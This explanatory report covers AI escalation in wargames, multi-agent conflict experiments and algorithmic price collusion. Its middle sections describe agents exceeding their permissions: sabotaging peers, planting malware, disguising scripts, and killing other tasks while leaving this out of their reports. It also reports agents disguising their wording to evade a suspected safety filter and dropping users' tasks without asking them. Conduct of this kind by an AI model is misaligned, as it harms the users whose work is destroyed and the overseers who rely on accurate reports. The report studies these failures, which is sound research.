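In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) suspect that escalation depends most on the goal an AI is given. They had AI players run two nuclear-armed states with a long border dispute. The players set their own aims and described their moves freely instead of picking from a menu. In the first version, the crisis included some nuclear demonstrations but no war. In the second, one side received new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war. In the third, that side also received an explicit objective of resolving the dispute on its own terms, and the game turned nuclear.

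League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and acknowledge that this can't settle the matter. Their set-up differed from Payne's in both the goals and the free choice of moves, and they don't know which difference mattered. Still, their result is a counterexample to the idea that language models escalate in every game. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* reports a similar pattern in other simulations, where nuclear use was usually limited and most games ended in stalemates, pauses or bargaining.

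In free-form games, unlike games with a menu of moves, somebody has to decide what each move leads to. If a language model shapes what the players attempt and also decides the results, it could escalate a crisis that the players were trying to calm. In *Position*, Matlin (2026) lists this among five ways such wargames can fail, and argues that no wargame of this kind should inform policy without a safety case that outsiders can audit.

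Developers have since released successors to the models in the benchmark and in Payne's and Touchent's studies, so the exact percentages are already out of date. *I gave five AIs the nuclear button* (Fitoussi, 2026), a blog post from November, informally tested more recent models. It asked them whether to destroy a missile battery that was about to kill 1,000 of their own civilians, when the strike would kill 1,000 enemy civilians. Claude Sonnet 5.5 struck in 27 of 32 runs when the enemy civilians were Chinese and in none of 32 when they were American. It struck in 10 of 12 runs when it played the United States against China, and never when it played China against the United States.

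This was one person's experiment with single decisions, and the larger Claude Opus 5.5 did not behave the same way. But an effect like this would matter if two rival governments consulted the same model, because only one of them would get advice to strike. A test that always put the model on the same side would miss the effect.

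## What do AI agents do when their instructions conflict?

The models in Payne's war games knew from the start that they had an opponent, but agents doing ordinary work may not be told about other agents whose instructions conflict with theirs. Anthropic tested this situation in its August 2026 study. In each run, three copies of one Claude model worked from separate virtual machines, and a fourth machine held a server program written in Python. One copy was told to move the program to Rust, another to Go and the third to TypeScript. None of them knew about the others at first. Anthropic did 120 runs for each model tested, each lasting up to four hours.

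There was only one server to convert, so at most one of the three agents could finish its job, but none had instructions to stop the others. Three human programmers in this position would probably have gone back to whoever assigned the work.

### From interference to sabotage

The agents went through much the same stages across runs. They noticed interference and quickly assumed it was deliberate. They protected their own versions of the program and began to sabotage the others. They disabled each other's user accounts, ran scripts that kept finding and stopping rival programs, and planted harmful code that looked like another agent's work. Anthropic calls some of this code self-replicating malware. Several agents also planned how to hide their actions. One Opus 4.8 agent disguised its program-stopping script as a routine health monitor.

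The Wikipedia bots that reverted each other's edits could only repeat the same edit, but an agent built on a language model can try something new when its last repair fails. If it restarts a program and somebody keeps stopping it, the agent may next try to stop that person or agent. Each response is then stronger than the last, which means the loop gain is above 1.

None of the imaginary users had asked for sabotage, so in RAND's terms this was accidental escalation.

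### How the fights ended

Anthropic sorted the runs into four outcomes. A run ended by force if one agent locked the others out, for example by removing their administrator rights. It ended in passivity if all but one agent gave up, and in a truce if all three agreed on a way to end the conflict, such as standing down. The remaining runs had not settled when the four hours were up.

| Model | Outcome |
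|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | Most runs ended by force or never settled |
| Opus 4.8 | Most runs settled within two hours |
| Mythos Preview | Most runs settled within two hours, some by a lockout that the agents later reversed |
| Mythos 5 | 98% of runs ended in a truce, some of them after a lockout |

In many of the truces, agents left apologies in the project's files or in the notes attached to their changes. They removed their harmful code, explained that their instructions conflicted and asked for a human to step in. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote, "I behaved badly with the cloaked daemon" (a disguised background program), and added that its peers had acted with integrity.

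A truce rate of 98% means about 118 of 120 runs, so chance is unlikely to have distorted it much. But all 120 runs repeated the same scenario, so they don't show what Mythos 5 would do in a different one.

### Mistaking a colleague for a saboteur

The agents correctly recognized that others were interfering with their work, but they misunderstood the reason. This error is central to the spiral model, and it soon produces evidence that seems to confirm the agents' mistaken explanation.

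Suppose an agent thinks there is a 10% chance that the other party is a saboteur and a 90% chance that it is a colleague with a conflicting task. Finding its program replaced should not change this estimate, since either of them would have replaced it. The agent now stops the other party's program, and the other party strikes back. If the agent expects this from 90% of saboteurs but only 10% of colleagues, its suspicion rises to

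(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 50%.

But the agent struck first. If it takes this into account, and expects 80% of colleagues to strike back when attacked, its suspicion rises only to

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.8) ≈ 11%.

The agents that stopped fighting did something like the second calculation. They realized the others had conflicting orders and used the shared project to tell them so. Anthropic suspects that the important difference between models is whether they consider what the other side is thinking and how it will react. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 repeatedly failed to do this and escalated the most. That fits the results, but the study reports no version in which the agents knew each other's orders from the start, which would have shown how much of the fighting came from the misunderstanding.

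### Attacks without suspicion

A later benchmark suggests that agents will start a conflict even when they have no reason to suspect anyone. In *ClashBench*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2026) built 268 cases in which a program was already using something an agent needed for its task, such as disk space, a file lock or a meeting room. They checked that the task worked when the resource was free and ran into trouble when it was not. The agent had enough privileges to shut the other program down, but nobody had authorised it to do so.

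Across 17 models from six families, the agent finished its own task and left the other task broken in 44.5% of runs. It deliberately interfered, successfully or not, in 57.1% of runs. In one run, GPT-5.5 had to start a training job and found another program using the graphics processor. It shut that program down and reported only that training was under way. Qwen3.8-Max cancelled a team's regular meeting to get a room for a client, and didn't mention the cancellation either.

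The other program never fought back in these cases, so the benchmark measures whether an agent starts a conflict but can't show whether the conflict would escalate. Every case also involves a conflict, so an agent's rate over a normal working day would be far lower. Still, an agent can do damage without believing it is under attack. In 31.9% of the successful takeovers, the agent's final report mentioned neither the conflict nor what it had done about it. If the broken task had belonged to another agent, that agent would have found its work destroyed for no visible reason, which is how the trouble in Anthropic's experiment began.

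Xie and colleagues found that telling agents not to affect existing tasks made takeovers less common but did not prevent them. They also found that takeovers were more common when agents had permission to stop local processes.

*Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) offers an explanation that does not require a mistaken belief. It finds that agents act against a peer when the peer's success lowers the agent's own score, the agent can see that it is losing, and a single permitted action would turn the peer's lead into its own. None of these conditions was enough alone. In one scenario, where agents competed for a slot, 43 of the 44 violations came from an agent that was shut out of the slot at the time.

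The agents in the language experiment had no score to compare, but their orders meant that each one's success was another's failure, and their administrator rights let them attack each other. The incentives may therefore have caused the first attack, and the assumption of malice may have made the later ones worse. These explanations call for different remedies, because telling agents about each other would clear up a misunderstanding but would not help an agent that correctly sees it is losing.

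### Are more capable models more restrained?

Anthropic concludes that a model's capability is separate from its willingness to cooperate. Its strongest models, the Mythos models, often locked the other agents out before settling the conflict peacefully, and Anthropic notes that models that are better at carrying out tasks can also resort to force faster.

The endings alone suggest that the two qualities are not independent. The oldest models mostly fought to a lockout or a stalemate, while the newest almost always reached a truce. However, a handful of models from one company can't establish a trend.

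Both readings can be right because they describe different parts of a run. A run counts as a truce if no agent does any harm, but also if one agent disables the others, then restores their access and apologises. The 98% figure therefore measures how reliably Mythos 5 reaches a truce, not how often it attacks first. A ten-minute lockout does no harm on a test server, but on a hospital's booking system it might do most of its damage before the agent restores access.

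Other evidence on the newer models is also mixed. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5, the safety report published with the model in June 2026, found that Mythos 5 took reckless or destructive actions for its users somewhat more often than Opus 4.8. It still did much better than Sonnet 4.6 on a related measure, reckless tool use. *CLASHarness* (Lai, Zhong et al., 2026) tested 15 models on office-style tasks in which other agents had sent outdated or contradictory reports. Weaker models tended to accept the reports, while stronger ones checked them against the evidence. But the best model, GPT-6 Astra, completed only 28.7% of the tasks, and even leading models failed at more than 58% of the closing steps, often because they did not release a shared lock or hand over the work.

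Greater capability therefore seems to help agents find out what is going on, and probably to end a conflict once they have. The evidence that it makes them less likely to cause one is much weaker. Even a small mistake, such as a forgotten lock, looks to the next agent just like someone blocking its work. Capability is also hard to separate from training, since newer models have usually had different safety training as well.

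### A truce that two users lost

In several runs, Mythos 5 agents settled the matter with a contest. They tested how well the program performed in each language and agreed that the winner would take over the project. The Rust agent had already reasoned that Rust would probably win, and called its proposal "self-serving but genuinely principled". It also reminded itself not to appear to be choosing measurements that favored its case. The Go and TypeScript agents lost, conceded politely and dropped the tasks their users had given them.

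The commentary *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026) points out that the agents reached a truce but still failed the users who had delegated work to them. Two of the three users were bound to be disappointed, because one program could not end up in three languages. But the agents never asked the users, who might have preferred the language their staff knew or kept the Python version, and an agent with a stake in the result chose the test. Both a contest and a truce that ends with a request for human help count towards the 98%, but the request is better because it leaves the decision with the users.

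Will Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation writes in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that an agent firmly committed to its task may take extreme measures against anyone in the way, while one that readily gives up its task for a group's may join in the group's wrongdoing. Anderson also warns that more aggressive training could make agents so eager to finish their tasks that small mistakes lead to surprising conflicts.

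An agent can also follow instructions from someone who has no authority to give them. In *Agents of Chaos* (February 2026), Shapira, Wendler and colleagues ran six agents for two weeks with their own email accounts, storage and chat channels, and invited twenty researchers to try to break them. Shapira asked Wendler's agent, Ash, to keep a fictional password secret. Ash revealed that a secret existed, and Shapira then pressed it to delete the email containing the password. Ash had no tool for deleting single emails. After Shapira twice approved a more drastic option, Ash reset its email setup without properly checking that the secret was gone. The reset damaged Wendler's property, and Ash lost access to its mail.

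Shapira and colleagues also report agents passing unsafe practices to one another, sharing libellous claims with other agents and getting caught in loops that used up resources. In these cases, the agents went along with each other too readily. The study's summary lists no case of two agents sabotaging each other, but its agents had less opportunity to do so because people started most of their actions and the agents rarely used the scheduling tools that would have let them work unprompted. One agent that handled email on its own kept answering messages it had already answered, because nobody had told it when to stop. Two such agents writing to each other could keep going indefinitely. The study set out to show that such failures can happen, so it doesn't report how often they do.

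Users can be worse off even when nothing dramatic happens. *Worse Together* (2026) compared separate agents for several users with a single coordinator in four environments. The separate agents often did worse, partly because work was left unfinished and some users' requests never reached or influenced an agent. The gap varied between models and environments, and in some cases the separate agents did better.

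### Crowding a queue

Anthropic also ran an experiment in which agents escalated with no sign of hostility. The agents had to submit jobs through a system with limited bandwidth and had no other way to coordinate. They soon set up background programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

Each agent had a good reason to ask more often. Suppose ten agents send requests at the same rate to a shared queue, which accepts jobs from each agent in proportion to its requests. An agent that doubles its rate raises its share from 10% to 2/11, or about 18%. When the other nine double theirs, every agent is back at 10% and the system has twice as many requests to handle. Each agent can then gain by doubling again, and would lose share by slowing down alone. If handling requests takes up bandwidth, fewer jobs get through after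 each round of doubling.

The published account doesn't describe how the rates changed during the run, so the agents may have pushed each other's rates up step by step, or they may all have chosen a very high rate at the start. Anthropic presents the result as an example of similar agents making similar choices, which suggests the second possibility, and that would be correlated behaviour rather than escalation. It is also unclear how many jobs the system could have accepted at most, so 117 might be a catastrophic result or only a poor one.

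A crowded queue like this may be harder to fix than a fight, because an agent in the queue sees only that its requests fail, not which other agents it could negotiate with. An agent under attack can at least discover that it has an opponent and propose a truce.

### Has this happened outside a test?

Anthropic says behaviour it saw in real-world deployment inspired the language experiment, but doesn't describe that behaviour. The best candidate is an incident in the Mythos 5 system card, although neither document connects the two. While monitoring the model's use inside the company, Anthropic found one case of what it called a "multiagent turf war". A faulty set-up had sometimes started several Mythos 5 agents, assigned to solve mathematics problems, in the same working directory, where they shared files, tools and a limit on how often they could call an outside service.

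Many of these agents stopped the others' programs and tried to protect their own. They gave programs misleading names, launched decoys and wrote background scripts to remove duplicates. Some wrongly concluded that a safety filter was reading their reasoning and stopping their programs because of certain keywords, so they began to disguise their vocabulary.

This incident is in one way more worrying than the experiment, because the agents had no conflicting instructions. They were working on mathematics, and a mistake in the set-up was enough to make them obstruct each other. Some then tried to evade the company's safeguards, which they blamed for damage that other agents had done. An agent that mistakes the cause of a conflict in this way can act against the people supervising it as well as against rival agents.

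The incident also casts some doubt on the 98% truce rate, because the same model fought here and the system card mentions no truce. The mathematics agents may have had less time, or no obvious place to leave messages. Mythos 5 may also behave better when it suspects it is being tested. According to the system card, it raised that suspicion about as often as Opus 4.8 and more often than Mythos Preview. When Anthropic artificially reduced this suspicion in other tests, the model's behaviour did not change dramatically, so suspicion is probably not the main reason for the truces.

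The experiment was also limited to Claude models, and the three agents in each run were copies of the same model, which may have made it easier for them to understand each other and reach a truce. The experimenters wrote the conflicting orders and granted the administrator rights. According to the commentary on the truces, these two conditions rarely occur together in normal use, so the experiment is more of a stress test. That is fair for conflicting orders, but in the mathematics incident a clash arose by accident.

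As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a rerun of the language experiment with other companies' models. The closest study, by Xie and colleagues, found that models from several developers will destroy another task to finish their own. It is still unknown whether those models would escalate against an opponent that fought back, or make peace as readily as Mythos 5.

It is also unclear how often such clashes happen. Anthropic reports that agents stopped each other's programs in well under 0.01% of the model outputs it monitored, but most of those outputs presumably came from agents working alone, where no clash was possible. The rate of clashes among agents that shared a workspace would be more useful, but the system card doesn't include it.

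## How can pricing programs learn to keep prices high without an agreement?

The agents in Anthropic's language experiment fought because only one of them could finish its job. Two sellers of the same product, by contrast, can both gain by keeping prices high, though each is tempted to undercut the other. Economists know when sellers can keep prices high without an agreement. Pricing programs have learned to do so in simulations, but researchers disagree about whether they do it by strategy or by mistake.

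### When undercutting stops paying

Suppose two sellers share a monopoly profit of 1 per period, so each earns ½. If one undercuts slightly, it takes the whole market and earns 1 once. The other then cuts its price to cost, and both earn 0 from then on. The discount factor, δ, is how much a profit in the next period is worth compared with the same profit now. Keeping the price up is worth ½ + ½δ + ½δ² + …, which adds up to ½/(1 − δ), while undercutting is worth 1. Colluding therefore pays at least as well when

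½/(1 − δ) ≥ 1, that is, when δ ≥ ½.

This is the earlier calculation for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with δ in place of the chance of another round. In practice δ reflects both interest rates and the chance that the market will still exist next time.

Slow responses make collusion harder to sustain. If the rival takes *k* periods to notice the undercut, the undercutter earns 1 in each of those periods, and the condition becomes δᵏ ≥ ½. With δ = 0.9, collusion survives a delay of six periods (0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53) but not seven (0.48). Extra sellers also make collusion harder, because each gets a smaller share. With *n* sellers the condition is δ ≥ 1 − 1/*n*, which is δ ≥ ¾ for four sellers. The condition must hold for every seller, and Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* that the less patient seller has the stronger reason to undercut.

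Frequent repricing makes the condition easy to meet. *Artificial Collusion* (den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2022) calculates that δ is about 0.9999 if a seller reprices daily and interest is 3.7% a year. Meeting the condition means high prices can last, but it doesn't guarantee that sellers will reach them. *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion* (Klein, 2018) reports that some economists doubt algorithms could settle on one collusive outcome without some form of illegal communication.

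### Learning by trial and error

Most of the experiments use Q-learning, a simple method in which a program keeps a table of estimates. Each entry, Q(*s*, *a*), estimates the total discounted profit from taking action *a* in situation *s* and then acting as well as the program knows how. After each period the program updates the entry it has just used:

new Q(*s*, *a*) = (1 − α) × old Q(*s*, *a*) + α × (profit + δ × best Q in the next situation)

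The learning rate, α, sets how much weight the latest result gets. Suppose both sellers charged the monopoly price last time, and the program now undercuts, an action it values at 6.00. It earns 0.37, slightly more than the 0.34 it would have earned by keeping its price up. But its best estimate for the next situation, in which it has just undercut, is only 5.00, because the rival usually responds with a low price. With α = 0.15 and δ = 0.95, the new estimate is

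0.85 × 6.00 + 0.15 × (0.37 + 0.95 × 5.00) ≈ 5.87.

The program now assigns a lower value to undercutting, even though the move made a good profit this time. After enough updates like this, it may stop undercutting, although nothing in its code refers to a price war or an agreement.

The program updates an entry only when it tries that action, so it has to try prices that look unprofitable. It usually starts by choosing prices at random and does so less often over time. At one commonly studied setting, about two-thirds of its prices are still random after 100,000 periods, and about 2% after a million. The rival is experimenting too, so each program is learning about an opponent that keeps changing, and there is no general guarantee that their strategies will ever stabilize.

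### Two sellers and fifteen prices

In the best-known experiment, from *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), two sellers offered similar but not identical products, each costing 1 to supply. Customers shifted gradually towards the cheaper one, and some bought neither. The competitive price was 1.47, and the price that maximised joint profit was about 1.93.

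The programs could choose among 15 evenly spaced prices from 1.43 to 1.97. They remembered only the two prices charged in the previous period, so each program's table covered 225 situations (15 × 15) and had 3,375 entries, one for each possible price in each situation. The programs had no way to communicate and no instruction to collude. Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of settings. They considered a session settled once neither program had changed its preferred price in any situation for 100,000 periods.

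Nearly all sessions settled, after about 400,000 periods at the fastest settings and several million at the slowest. The average profit gain was between 70% and 90%, depending on the settings, where 0% is the competitive level and 100% is the joint monopoly level. The table shows how the gain varied when Calvano and colleagues changed one feature of their main setting at a time.

| Market | Average profit gain |
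|---|---|
| Two sellers (main setting) | 85% |
| Three sellers | 64% |
| Four sellers | 56% |
| One seller enters and leaves at random | below 60% |
| Two short-sighted sellers (δ = 0.35) | 16% |

Competitive programs could show a gain of about 12% because the exact competitive price was not on the list, so the short-sighted sellers were close to competing, as were programs with no memory. A threat to punish undercutting should not work in either case, so the results suggest that the high prices depended on such threats.

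### The forced price cut

High prices alone do not prove collusion. Calvano and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Waltman and Kaymak in which programs restricted their output, which raises prices. Programs that had no memory and gave no weight to future profits restricted output even more than the others, although they could not have been responding to threats.

To check for threats in their own experiment, Calvano and colleagues waited until the programs had settled, then forced one of them to cut its price for a single period. They chose the cut that would earn it the most in that period, and afterward let both programs follow the rules they had learned. The rival cut its price in the next period. Both prices then climbed back gradually, usually within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the first program lost more from the cut than it gained.

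When both programs had settled at 1.78 and one cut its price by almost any amount, its rival dropped to about 1.54. After a small cut, both prices therefore fell further before recovering. This may also be a sign of punishment, because prices that were simply drifting back to their resting point would not have fallen further first.

The programs had also learned to stop punishing. Permanent punishment, as in the calculation above, would have worked badly during training because a random experiment would soon have triggered it. The learned rules are closer to the forgiving strategies that outperform tit-for-tat when players make mistakes.

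Each program learned a strategy specific to its partner. When Calvano and colleagues paired programs from different sessions, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%. It then recovered to somewhat below its original level in less than a tenth of the original learning time.

### Sellers who take turns

Real sellers rarely change prices at the same moment. In Klein's simulation, two programs took turns setting prices, and each saw only the other's current price. The products were identical, so the cheaper seller got every customer.

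With seven possible prices, 667 of 1,000 runs ended in a collusive equilibrium, in which profits were above the competitive level and neither program could have done better by changing its rule alone. In 241 of those runs, the sellers reached the monopoly price. When Klein forced one seller to cut its price in these 241 runs, the cut set off a price war that left that seller worse off. After a few periods, the price jumped straight back to the monopoly level.

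With 25 possible prices, there were almost no equilibria. Instead, prices fell in small steps until one program raised its price sharply and the cycle began again, a pattern also seen at petrol stations. The same program always made the costly increase, and the other profited from it. Average profits stayed above the competitive benchmark, but in most runs at least one program failed to find its best rule, so high prices can come partly from poor learning.

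### High prices without a threat

Programs can also miss the benefits of undercutting because they experiment at the same time. Klein describes a study by Hansen, Misra and Pai in which each program tested the prices that still had the greatest potential. When demand was fairly predictable, both programs saw similar results and tended to test the same prices at the same time, so neither learned what it would earn by charging less than the other.

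The prisoner's dilemma table from the start of this report shows how this can happen if cooperating means charging a high price. Suppose the two programs' choices match with probability *c*. A high price then earns 3*c* on average, and a low price earns *c* + 5(1 − *c*) = 5 − 4*c*. If the programs experiment independently, *c* is ½, and the low price looks better because it earns 3 on average while the high price earns 1.5. Once *c* exceeds 5/7, or about 71%, the high price looks better. This effect may be fragile, since Klein notes that a similar effect in another model disappeared after minor changes to the payoffs.

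Pricing programs can also learn to keep prices high because of the learning rule itself. Keppo and colleagues call this "spontaneous coupling" and credit it to Banchio and Mantegazza. If a program updates its estimate only for the price it just charged, it keeps old estimates for every other price, and shared experiences can make two programs' estimates move together.

Suppose two programs use the same payoffs, have no memory of each other's prices and maximize only current profit. Their learning rate is ½. Both have been charging the high price, which they estimate is worth 3, and they have an old estimate of 1.75 for the low price. Program A then tries the low price at random.

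| Round | A charges | B charges | Profits (A, B) | A's new estimates (high, low) | B's new estimates (high, low) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | low, at random | high | 5, 0 | 3.00, 3.38 | 1.50, 1.75 |
| 2 | low | low | 1, 1 | 3.00, 2.19 | 1.50, 1.38 |
| 3 | high | high | 3, 3 | 3.00, 2.19 | 2.25, 1.38 |

The two programs returned to the high price together because the same bad round lowered both their estimates of what the low price earns. This looks like A cheating, B punishing it and the two then making peace, but neither program had information about what the other did. If each program had also calculated what the price it didn't choose would have earned, it would have found that the low price was always better. According to den Boer and colleagues, Asker, Fershtman and Pakes found that programs which learn this way reach competitive prices.

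*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024), by Arunachaleswaran and colleagues, describes a third route, in which one seller, A, runs an ordinary learning program and the other, B, optimises against it. Suppose customers will pay up to 10 and supply costs nothing. B sets its price at random, charging 4.90 half the time and 10 the other half. A's program can charge 4.89 and always make the sale, or charge 9.99 and make it half the time, which earns almost 5 on average. It therefore learns to charge 9.99. B sells whenever it charges 4.90 and earns 2.45 on average, while competition would have left both sellers with almost nothing. B's prices do not depend on A's, so they contain no threat, and 9.99 is A's best response to them.

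Threats and learning errors can each produce high profits in the same kind of market. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated well-informed trading programs and found that the programs sometimes earned these profits by using strategies triggered by price movements. Under other conditions, the profits came from a learning bias that the researchers call over-pruning.

### Strategy or failure to learn?

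The cause of the high prices matters because, as Calvano and colleagues argue, firms would soon replace a program that earned far less profit than it could. They would keep the program if its high prices came from a good strategy.

Den Boer and colleagues think the evidence for strategy is much weaker than it looks. Their simplest objection is that the programs take too long to learn. With a discount factor of δ = 0.95, a seller's profits after the first 165 periods add less than 0.1% to the discounted value of all its profits. But the programs need at least 400,000 periods to settle, and they choose almost every price in the first 165 at random.

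This objection is strongest if 0.95 describes the owner's patience. If a period lasts one minute, 400,000 periods take about nine months, and an owner who cared only about the first 165 periods would be looking less than three hours ahead. Few businesses are that impatient. But setting δ much closer to 1 may not help. Den Boer and colleagues found that in a simplified version with two prices, the share of collusive equilibria then fell to zero. A patient owner could leave the program's δ at 0.95, but would still have to accept many random prices for months.

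Calvano and colleagues reply that profits begin to rise long before the programs settle, and that firms could train them in a simulation first. Den Boer and colleagues doubt that simulated training would work, because a program cannot learn what real customers want without selling to them. Slow training may also matter less for newer systems. Lee (2026) put language models in a similar market in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, and some kept prices well above the competitive level within 200 periods.

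Another objection is that most of the 15 available prices were above the competitive price, so even programs choosing at random would have had a profit gain of about 50%. With prices spread evenly around the competitive one, random choices would have earned over a fifth less than competitive pricing. This is a good reason not to count profits made during training as collusion. But it doesn't explain the final results, because the programs had almost stopped choosing at random by then, and short-sighted programs using the same list had a gain of only 16%. When Calvano and colleagues extended the list down to just below cost, the gain stayed above 60%.

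In the two-price version, den Boer and colleagues could examine every possible pair of rules. Of 1,000 runs, about 43% ended in a collusive equilibrium. In most of these, each program charged the high price if both had charged the same price last time, and the low price otherwise. Another 4% ended in constant competition, and the remaining 53% ended in no equilibrium. Yet both sellers were charging the high price about 75% of the time, so much of the high pricing did not come from collusive equilibria.

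Other studies suggest that the outcome depends on the details of the programs and the market. Den Boer and colleagues cite Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov, who found that more sophisticated programs moved towards competitive prices, and Epivent and Lambin, who found price patterns that looked more like a failure to compete than collusion. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues note in *Institutional AI* (2026) that some learning methods can reach the competitive outcome when sellers choose quantities instead of prices. The conclusion that pricing programs collude is therefore too broad, even for simulations.

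### Would anyone choose these programs?

Den Boer and colleagues also tested Q-learning against Exp3, a standard method that ignores the rival's prices and is more likely to choose prices that have earned more. The table shows the results for δ = 0.9999 as percentages on the profit-gain scale, with A's first, but these figures include profits made during training.

| | B uses Q-learning | B uses Exp3 |
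|---|---|---|
| **A uses Q-learning** | 49, 49 | 26, 62 |
| **A uses Exp3** | 62, 26 | 37, 37 |

The choice of program is itself a prisoner's dilemma. Each owner does better with Exp3 whatever the other uses, but both do better if both use Q-learning than if both use Exp3. Owners might still stay with Q-learning if they noticed each other's choices and could switch later, but that would be collusion between the owners rather than between their programs.

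The 2026 journal version of *Artificial Collusion* adds that the sellers in these experiments use the same method with the same settings and start at the same moment. It argues that such close matching suggests the sellers would need an explicit cartel agreement. That is probably too strong, since sellers who buy software from the same company could have similar programs without agreeing to. But the criticism is fair for experiments in which each program's only opponent is a copy of itself.

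### Telling the two apart

The best test of whether programs have learned to keep prices high is to stop the learning and calculate the most profitable response to each program's final rule. If a seller could have earned clearly more by undercutting its rival, its program had failed to learn. If it could not, the rival's response must be what makes undercutting unprofitable, because undercutting at these prices would raise the seller's profit for one period.

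Calvano and colleagues made this calculation. In their main setting, both programs were responding as well as they could in about half the sessions, with an average profit gain of 85%. By this strict standard, the high prices in those sessions rested on strategy. Many of the other sessions were close, since programs fell short of their best response by only 0.2% on average across all sessions. The proportion meeting this standard is not far from the 43% that den Boer and colleagues found with two prices, though the remaining runs in their study seem less close to meeting it.

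The forced price cut is a useful check, but it can mislead. Den Boer and colleagues constructed a pair of rules in which a forced cut by the first seller leads to a brief price war, a loss for that seller and a return to high prices. These rules are not an equilibrium, because the second seller could undercut the first in every period without being punished. Forcing a cut by each seller in turn would expose the problem. Researchers should also examine runs one by one, since an average over 1,000 runs can show a pattern that few runs followed.

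Den Boer and colleagues recommend also testing lasting changes and price increases. Calvano and colleagues mapped one session in full and found that after any departure from the usual pair of prices, the programs first moved towards low prices and then climbed back. This happened even when a seller had raised its price, which a cartel would have no obvious reason to punish.

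## Is there tacit collusion in real markets and among language models?

The Q-learning programs set prices in markets that researchers had designed. In a real market, outsiders can't see a seller's costs or software and can't force a price cut to see how rivals respond, so economists have to infer collusion mostly from prices. Language models are easier to study because researchers can rerun the same market many times, but nearly all the evidence about them comes from simulations.

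### Petrol stations in Germany

The best-known field study, by Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), covers German petrol stations. As Lee summarises it, margins rose after both stations in a local duopoly adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. Assad and colleagues inferred adoption from pricing patterns. For example, a station that suddenly changes its price more often and responds faster to its neighbour has probably installed the software.

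Margins rose only when both stations adopted the software, which suggests that the two programs affect each other. If the software raised margins only by forecasting demand better, a lone adopter should have gained too. The theory of collusion also predicts that both must adopt, because a station can still profit from a price cut if its rival takes all day to respond.

The higher margins could have other explanations. Stations choose when to adopt the software, and two neighbours might both do so after a local change that would have raised their margins anyway, such as the closure of a third station. Because adoption is inferred from prices, two stations that stopped competing for some other reason might also look like adopters. Even if the software did raise margins, it may have done so because the programs failed to learn that undercutting is profitable, not because they learned to punish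 it.

Keppo and colleagues suggest that collusion may need similar algorithms, since margins at German stations rose only when all local competitors adopted pricing software. But two stations can adopt programs from different vendors, so this result shows only that both needed software, not that their programs had to be similar. The result is fairly good evidence that pricing programs can raise prices by interacting, but weaker evidence of how they do it.

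### Higher prices from speed alone

Brown and MacKay (2023) showed that prices can also rise without collusion. According to Lee, they found that when some sellers adopt faster pricing technology than others, all the sellers' prices go up.

Suppose two sellers, A and B, have no costs, and each sells 84 − 3 × (its own price) + 2 × (the other's price) units. If they set prices at the same time, the competitive price is 21. Suppose instead that A changes its price once a week, while B can reprice immediately and always picks its most profitable response. A knows that B will follow it part of the way up or down, so A would gain fewer customers by cutting its price and lose fewer by raising it. A's best price is then 24, and B responds with 22.

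| | A's price | B's price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal speed | 21 | 21 | 1,323 | 1,323 |
| B is faster | 24 | 22 | 1,344 | 1,452 |

Both sellers earn more and customers pay more, but B only maximises its current profit and never punishes A, so a regulator looking for threats would not find any.

This mechanism doesn't explain the German result very well. One fast seller is enough to raise prices under it, but German margins did not rise when only one station adopted. The mechanism may matter more in online retail, where some shops reprice many times a day and others once a week. Even there, a price gap between fast and slow sellers could have another cause. For example, a large retailer may have both better software and cheaper supplies.

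### Price wars that reset

Musolff found that sellers on Amazon undercut each other until one reset its price to a high level, and then the undercutting began again. Lee describes these price cycles as consistent with tacit collusion.

Suppose two sellers take turns undercutting each other by 10 cents, from $15 down to $10, then one raises its price back to $15 and the cycle repeats. They spend almost all their time in a price war, yet the average price is about $12.50. The first seller to raise its price loses sales until the other follows, so the increase makes sense only if that seller expects the other to follow.

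However, this expectation need not involve a threat. In Klein's simulation, similar cycles appeared when two Q-learning programs failed to reach an equilibrium. A person may also have written the reset into the program, hoping that rivals would follow. The owner would then have planned the cycle and intended the high prices.

Adams and colleagues, cited in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), found that the share of pricing jobs involving AI has grown more than tenfold since 2010 and that markups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing. Those firms may have been doing better for other reasons. None of these studies isolates language models, which Keppo and colleagues say are too new in pricing to have produced public data at scale. But some firms do use them. Delta Air Lines has announced that generative AI sets part of its domestic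 fares.

### Two ways to ask for profit

Fish and colleagues put two GPT-4 agents in the market that Calvano and colleagues used for Q-learning, where the competitive price is 1.47 and the joint monopoly price is about 1.93. In each of 300 periods, each agent received its cost, a price ceiling and up to 100 periods of both sellers' prices, along with its own sales and profits. It also received its own notes from the previous period. Neither agent was told how demand worked or that its rival was a program, and the two could communicate only through their prices.

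Fish and colleagues tried two versions of the instructions, both of which made long-run profit the top priority. In the first, they added that the agent "should not take actions which undermine profitability". In the second, they encouraged risky or aggressive experiments and mentioned that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold".

Both versions led to prices above the competitive level over 21 runs each. Prices were substantially higher with the first version, sometimes above the monopoly price, and profits came close to the monopoly level. The average price with the second version was 1.69 in the last 50 periods, and the profit gain was about 55%. Agents with the first version also knew that a lower price sells more, and said so when asked, so the second version told them nothing new but probably made undercutting more prominent.

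In another test, Fish and colleagues added a statement to the second version that earlier profits are always better than later ones. In theory, impatience makes collusion harder, but the average price barely changed. Keppo and colleagues told two agents to care only about current profit, a much stronger instruction, and those agents did compete. A mild preference for early profits may be too weak to matter, or the model may not turn such a phrase into a calculation.

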